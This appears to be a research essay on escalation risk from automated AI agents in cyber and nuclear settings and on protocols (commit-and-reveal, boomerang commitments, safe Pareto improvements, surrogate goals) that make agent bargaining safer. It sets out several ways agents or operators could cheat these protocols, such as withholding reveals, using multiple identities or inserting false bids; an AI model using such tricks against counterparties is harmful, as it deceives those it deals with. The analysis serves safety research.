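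A mistaken defensive action within a state's own network can cause an outage, but a mistaken strike on another state's network looks like an attack, and it starts an exchange if the other side also responds automatically. Suppose two states each run a system that strikes back without human approval, and each system has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. They have a 52 per cent chance of fighting within a year. If a person reviews each alarm and catches nine in ten of the false ones, the chance falls to 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short delay can be worth more when the response crosses a border.

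Yazdinejad and colleagues note that even defensive measures, such as blocking traffic or isolating part of a grid, may disrupt a neighbouring country before anyone there has received a warning. International rules on cyber operations depend on a state's intent, but in such a case no person intended the disruption. While its systems were failing, the neighbouring country would have to decide whether the disruption was an accident.

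In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the US promises to use AI agents to scale both "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The article summarises a report on agents that could carry out whole campaigns at the level of the best state hackers, and explains how they might cause a war that nobody wanted. An operation could spread further than planned, or the other side could mistake it for an attack on the systems that control its nuclear weapons. At machine speed, the crisis might begin before either government could explain itself. The article describes this outcome as unlikely but very damaging, and recommends that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems.

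Just Security acknowledges that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. It attributes this partly to human operators, who calibrated each operation and could pause or abort it. A shortage of skilled people has also limited these operations. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, after the attackers had used up their prepared resources. This record is therefore stronger evidence about operations that people run than about AI agents that need fewer people and act faster than anyone can supervise.

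Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the superpowers' regional conflicts during the Cold War never led to a war between them because both sides managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. They attribute this partly to decision times measured in hours, direct communication and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. If AI shortens decision times, the absence of a superpower war in that period becomes a less reliable guide to future risk.

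### False alarms and the time to decide

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear crossed the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer there realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies retells the incident from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*.

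The alarm was fast but wrong, and the interval before take-off gave an officer time to discover the error. If the alarm had launched the aircraft directly, the officer could not have corrected it. A similar pause mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. The system used no machine learning, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A warning system that did would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones, and an officer who trusted it too much might not question its warning as Petrov did.

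If the attack had been real, the defender could have lost its aircraft by waiting, so these incidents do not show that delay is always safer. The pressure to act depends on how much a side would lose if it were attacked first, as in the condition for peace discussed earlier.

Faster machines can also give leaders more time to decide. Leaders have roughly the time an attack takes to arrive, minus the time needed to detect and confirm it and to carry out a response. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detection and response take 10 minutes each, which leaves 10 minutes to decide. Better sensors that halve the detection time leave 15. With the original sensors, faster missiles that arrive in 20 minutes leave none. The roundtable's *Introduction* says that satellites can warn leaders earlier and relieve the pressure to decide quickly, while other new technologies reduce the time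 available and make people fall back on mental shortcuts. The effect of speed on the risk of war therefore depends on which step becomes faster and whether leaders use any time they gain.

Horowitz gives several reasons to think that people exaggerate the danger from AI in nuclear systems. Armed forces want their equipment to work and test it strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions. He acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence either way, because states have only begun to use AI in these systems.

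His main argument is that a state is less likely to automate if it is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such a state can wait until it knows what has happened, so it has little reason to let a machine decide. A state that doubts it could retaliate may automate its warnings or let local commanders launch without asking permission. AI could create such doubts. If one side's networks of drones and undersea sensors can track a rival's mobile missiles and submarines, that side gets better warning and more time to decide. The rival would have less time, because it could no longer count on those weapons surviving a first strike.

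## Timing protocols for AI agents and the conditions they need

Agents that trade, bid or book through a common venue may have a referee that can make them wait, because the venue can decide when a move counts. Two hostile states have no such referee. A *protocol* is a set of rules about which messages agents may send and when those messages take effect. The right protocol stops the fastest agent from setting the order of moves, but each design leaves some way to cheat.

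### Sealed moves

In a *commit-and-reveal* protocol, each agent locks in a move that nobody else can read, and reveals it only after the others have locked in theirs. To lock in its move, the agent runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint or find a second text that produces the same one.

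Suppose A and B both want the last delivery slot of the day, with the same Chicken payoffs as earlier. An agent gets 2 if it alone claims the slot and 0 if it yields to the other's claim. If both yield, each gets 1, and if both claim, each gets −10.

| Step | Message | What the other agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends the fingerprint 9c41 | A has chosen |
| 2 | B sends the fingerprint e07b | B has chosen |
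| 3 | The venue announces that it has both and will accept no changes | Both moves are final |
| 4 | A reveals "claim" and the random number 58213 | A's move, which B checks against 9c41 |
| 5 | B reveals "yield" and the random number 90467 | B's move, which A checks against e07b |

B gains nothing by sending its fingerprint after A's. There are only two possible moves, so without the random numbers B could compute the fingerprints of "claim" and "yield" and see which one A had sent.

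The weak point is step 5. If both agents have sealed "claim", B knows after step 4 that revealing its own move will cost it 10, so it may stay silent. The venue can respond in several ways:

- **Treat silence as yielding.** B then gets 0 and A gets 2, and nobody collides. But sealing "claim" no longer carries any risk, so both agents always do it, and whoever reveals first gets the slot. The speed race has only moved to step 4.
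- **Cancel the round.** In matching pennies, the agent that reveals second can then cancel whenever it has lost. It wins half the time and never loses.
- **Keep a deposit.** The deposit has to exceed what the agent saves by staying silent, which is 1 in matching pennies and 10 in Chicken. In Chicken, however, a deposit that large forces the agents into a collision that silence would have prevented. An honest agent whose connection fails also loses its deposit.

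### Shared rounds and assigned turns

A venue that everyone trusts can make moves simultaneous without using fingerprints. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that asks one language model for a message, stores it, asks the other model for its message, and delivers both only when both models have finished. The program collects their actions in the same way. Neither model sees the other's move before making its own, so the moves count as simultaneous even though the program calls one model first. Exchanges do the same with orders in batch auctions. Each round must last long enough for the slowest agent to respond, or that agent cannot take part.

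The venue can instead make the order visible and decide who goes first. If A and B meet repeatedly and take turns going first, they never collide, and each gets 2 in one encounter and 0 in the next. Each therefore averages 1 per encounter, compared with 0.91 when they choose simultaneously.

Rotation is fair only if the stakes are similar each time. If a slot is worth ten times as much before a holiday, the agent that leads that day does much better. A public coin toss before each encounter gives both agents the same chance of the valuable turn. An owner could also get more turns by entering several agents under different names. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that checking identities is not a practical defence against this kind of trick, which is easier for software agents than for people.

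### Commitments that come back

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for taming commitment races. Agents may still rush to commit, but no commitment binds until a fixed trial period has passed. The moment at which the period ends is the commitment's *freeze time*. The protocol has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment freezes a fixed time after its publication, and nobody can shorten the wait.
2. Before the freeze time, the agent sends a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it reveals that decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment.
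3. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment freezes first.

Suppose the trial period is one minute and the agents see each other's commitments after four seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | A publishes a claim to the slot, which will freeze at 12:01:01 |
| 12:00:02 | B, which cannot yet see A's claim, publishes its own, which will freeze at 12:01:02 |
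| 12:00:05 | B sees A's claim |
| 12:00:53 | B seals the decision "withdraw if A keeps its claim" |
| 12:00:55 | A seals the decision "keep" |
| After 12:01:02 | Both reveal; A's claim binds and B's lapses |

In an ordinary race, these two claims would have collided. Here B does not get the slot but avoids the loss of 10. The trial period has to be longer than the visibility lag plus the time an agent needs to think and reply. It also gives agents time to discover clashes between complicated commitments when those clashes are not obvious at first.

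The second rule stops a new race from starting. If A could prove early that it would keep its claim, it would otherwise hurry to do so, but under the protocol, proving this to B would let B cancel the claim.

A fourth rule allows the agents to improve on a hasty result. Suppose the slot is worth 4 to B instead of 2. B could offer A 3 to give it up, leaving A with 3 instead of 2 and B with 1 instead of 0. But B's offer freezes after A's claim, so A would have to withdraw first and trust B to pay. The rule lets B invite A to make its decision depend on B's later decision. A may refuse, because an agent that cannot respond to its rival is in a stronger position.

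A still gains from publishing one second earlier, so the protocol does not remove the first race and mainly makes losing it less harmful. B might also keep its claim regardless, to build a reputation for never backing down. A could also announce its decision publicly and hire a reliable third party to seal it. Nobody could cancel the sealed decision, because nobody could prove what it was, but B might still believe the announcement.

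### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Agents might refuse the seemingly simpler option of each committing to claim the slot unless the other has already done so. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains why. If a rival knows that an agent will back down from a clash, the rival has a reason to demand more. The agent may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, and so may its rival.

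Even programs that can read each other's code may fail to agree. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two assistants have to schedule a meeting at one of three times. The first is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, both owners get 0. If each owner expects the other's program to give way to an inflexible one, each submits a program that always chooses that owner's favourite time, and the meeting never happens.

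The proposed fix is a *renegotiation* clause. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If they would clash, and the other program contains a matching clause, both choose the third time, and each owner gets 1. The clause doesn't change either program's initial demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each owner expects to do at least as well with some such clause as without one, provided that the owner doesn't expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

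### Keeping the bargain but not the war

The renegotiation clause is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who either sends troops to demand the desert or holds back. If only one representative demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1. If both demand it, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

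The governments can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as though it still meant a loss of 3. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain in the same way. But if their demands clash, each country actually ends up with 1.

In the equilibrium where both representatives randomise, each demands the desert one time in four, so they clash once in 16 disputes. The new instructions replace a loss of 3 with a gain of 1 in those cases, which raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know these odds to adopt the instructions, because they are at least as good for both countries in every case.

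One side can also do this alone by giving its agent a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a company leaves a local market. The advertisements would cost the company $1,000. The company tells its agent to take a threat by the rival to burn $90 of its own money as seriously as the advertising threat, although burning the money would not hurt the company.

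| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
| Rival's cost if the agent refuses | $100 | $90 |
| Company's cost if the agent refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
| Rival's average cost from refusals | $40 | $36 |
| Company's average cost from refusals | $400 | $0 |

The rival has the same chance of getting its way and saves a little money, so it should switch to the harmless threat.

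Ordinary Chicken has no harmless substitute for a collision, but an outside investor can supply one, according to Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The two agents that want the delivery slot would each announce "claim" or "yield" without acting on it. If both announce "claim", they share the slot's value of 2 and pay the investor 22, which leaves each with −10. This is as bad for them as a collision, so each should still claim one time in eleven. An investor who expects this would pay about 0.18 in advance for a one-in-121 chance of receiving 22. The agents split that sum, which raises each one's average payoff from 0.91 to 1. The method works only if the payoffs can be turned into money. The agents must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to raise the price by making a clash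 more likely.

#### Why agents might decline

An agreement that makes conflict less harmful can tempt a party to demand more. If one country's representative always demanded the desert while the other demanded it only as often as before, the first country's average payoff would be 1.75 and the second's 0.25. The second country would have done better if war were still possible. A government will therefore agree only if it can confirm that the other side's demands have not risen. It may also fear that countries that refuse the agreement will bargain harder against those that accept it.

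The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One side might want to settle clashes by simulating a war it expects to win, and the other by tossing a coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested thousands of randomly generated games and found that payments between players made safe improvements much more common, but tended to make it harder to choose among them.

DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals may work only if an owner adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands cares about the threats they may provoke, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later deflect any threats, the owner risks nothing by demanding more.

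### What researchers have built

Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 as a common standard for how AI agents find each other and exchange messages. It doesn't specify how they should bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) presents two sets of rules that could run on top of A2A. In the first, agents alternate numbered offers until a fixed deadline. The second is a sealed-bid auction that uses digital fingerprints. A program between the agents checks each message and returns any that breaks the rules.

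They tested the first set with two small Llama models from Meta. Two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different good more. Splitting both goods evenly would achieve 75 per cent of the possible value. The table gives the average share of that value achieved in 30 negotiations of each kind, counting failures as zero.

| Model | Free conversation | Rules only | Rules and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
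| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 84% | 83% |

The rules seem to have helped more than the checking did, although checking made the results less variable. The figure for free conversation with Llama 3.1 is slightly too low because the scoring program missed two agreements.

In the auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best to bid honestly, offering what the item is worth to it. With both models, the agent that valued the item most won every time. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid exactly matched the bidder's value in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1's did in only one. A protocol that rewards honesty in theory therefore doesn't guarantee honest agents. None of these tests included an agent that answered late or refused to reveal its bid, and the auction rules don't cover either case.

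In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Instructing a model to treat the two threats alike worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better: the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked about as well on GPT-3.5, the only model they fine-tuned.

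They also tested whether the methods changed how the models treated burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent and fine-tuning by about 9 per cent. No live opponent took part in these tests, so they don't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

### Five conditions

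Each of these designs makes interaction safer only if five conditions hold. The parties must be unable to act outside the venue, others must be able to verify commitments, and the operator must be trustworthy. Delay must do less harm than the conflict it prevents, and the new order must improve outcomes in the game the agents are actually playing.

| Design | How to get round it | What others must verify | What a dishonest operator could do | What it delays | Games it suits |
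|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | Bind oneself publicly beforehand | The reveal fits the fingerprint | Block a reveal | Each move, by one extra message | Speed races, matching pennies |
| Shared rounds | Bind oneself publicly beforehand | The round closed on time | Read moves early | Everyone, until the round ends | Speed races, matching pennies |
| Assigned turns | Bind oneself before one's turn | Each owner has one identity | Sell the first turn | Everyone, until the slower agent moves | Chicken with known payoffs, stag hunt |
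| Boomerang | Commit elsewhere, with no trial period | The time of publication | Backdate a claim | Every commitment, by the trial period | Races to claim a prize |
| Conditional programs | Swap the program after inspection | The program that is running | Leak one program before the other arrives | The move, until inspection ends | Clashes with an acceptable fallback |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Carry out the old threat anyway | Demands have not risen | Misreport a clash | Little, once the parties agree | Conflicts with a harmless substitute |

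An agent often has a strong reason to act outside the venue. In Chicken, an agent that visibly commits to claiming outside the venue gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 0.91 it averages in a shared round. Preventing this is probably the hardest part of the boomerang protocol, which needs most agents to use one system and shun commitments made anywhere else.

The designs also differ in how easily others can verify a commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) favours promises that outsiders can check by watching what the agents do, and that courts or a loss of reputation can enforce. Checking a promise about an agent's goals, such as a surrogate goal, requires seeing how the agent makes decisions. Sun and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 these made even a small language model 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems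 instead relied on catching and fining cheats, which fails when one breach earns more than the fine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that better verification can also make aggressive commitments more believable, and so more attractive.

An operator that sees the moves first can profit from them. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, the auctioneer receives each bid in readable form along with its fingerprint. If the bids are 40, 65 and 90, the winner should pay the second-highest bid, 65, but the auctioneer could add a false bid of 89 and charge that instead. An operator may also take bribes to misreport what an agent has committed to, according to Sun and colleagues, because no single agent can prove the lie. If bidders sent only the fingerprints until bidding closed, that would prevent the false bid, but the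 operator could still refuse to pass on an agent's message.

The earlier race for the delivery slot shows when a trial period is worth the delay. When the window for committing was ten times as long as the visibility lag, each agent's payoff averaged −1.09. Under the boomerang protocol, it would average 1 if each agent were equally likely to be first and the second always withdrew. The trial period is then worthwhile if waiting reduces each agent's payoff by less than 2.09. With a window of a hundred lags, the average payoff without the protocol is 0.78, so the reduction must be less than 0.22. A grid operator that has milliseconds to isolate a substation has no time for a trial period.

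Forcing agents to move simultaneously can make even an honest, fast venue more dangerous. When A visibly goes first in Chicken and both agents know the payoffs, they never collide and together earn 2. If the venue hides their moves and each agent loses 1 in a collision instead of 10, each claims half the time in the equilibrium where both randomise. They then collide in one encounter out of four, and their combined earnings fall from 2 to 1. B still prefers hidden moves because its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5.

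Simultaneous moves help when speed would otherwise decide who wins. Suppose the venue instead gives the slot, worth 2, to whichever claim arrives first, so claims can't collide, and either owner can pay 0.8 for a faster connection. If only one pays, it wins the slot and nets 1.2. If both pay, each wins half the time and nets 0.2 on average. Paying is better for each owner whether or not the other pays, so both pay. If the venue collects claims in a shared round and draws the winner at random, a faster connection gives no advantage, so neither owner pays for one and each gets 1 on average.

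A venue often won't know which equilibrium its agents will reach, so it can't always calculate such averages. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops methods for showing that one game is better than another whichever equilibrium the players choose. These methods would not show that hiding the moves in Chicken is better, because the agents might still settle on A claiming and B yielding, which changes nothing, or they might collide.
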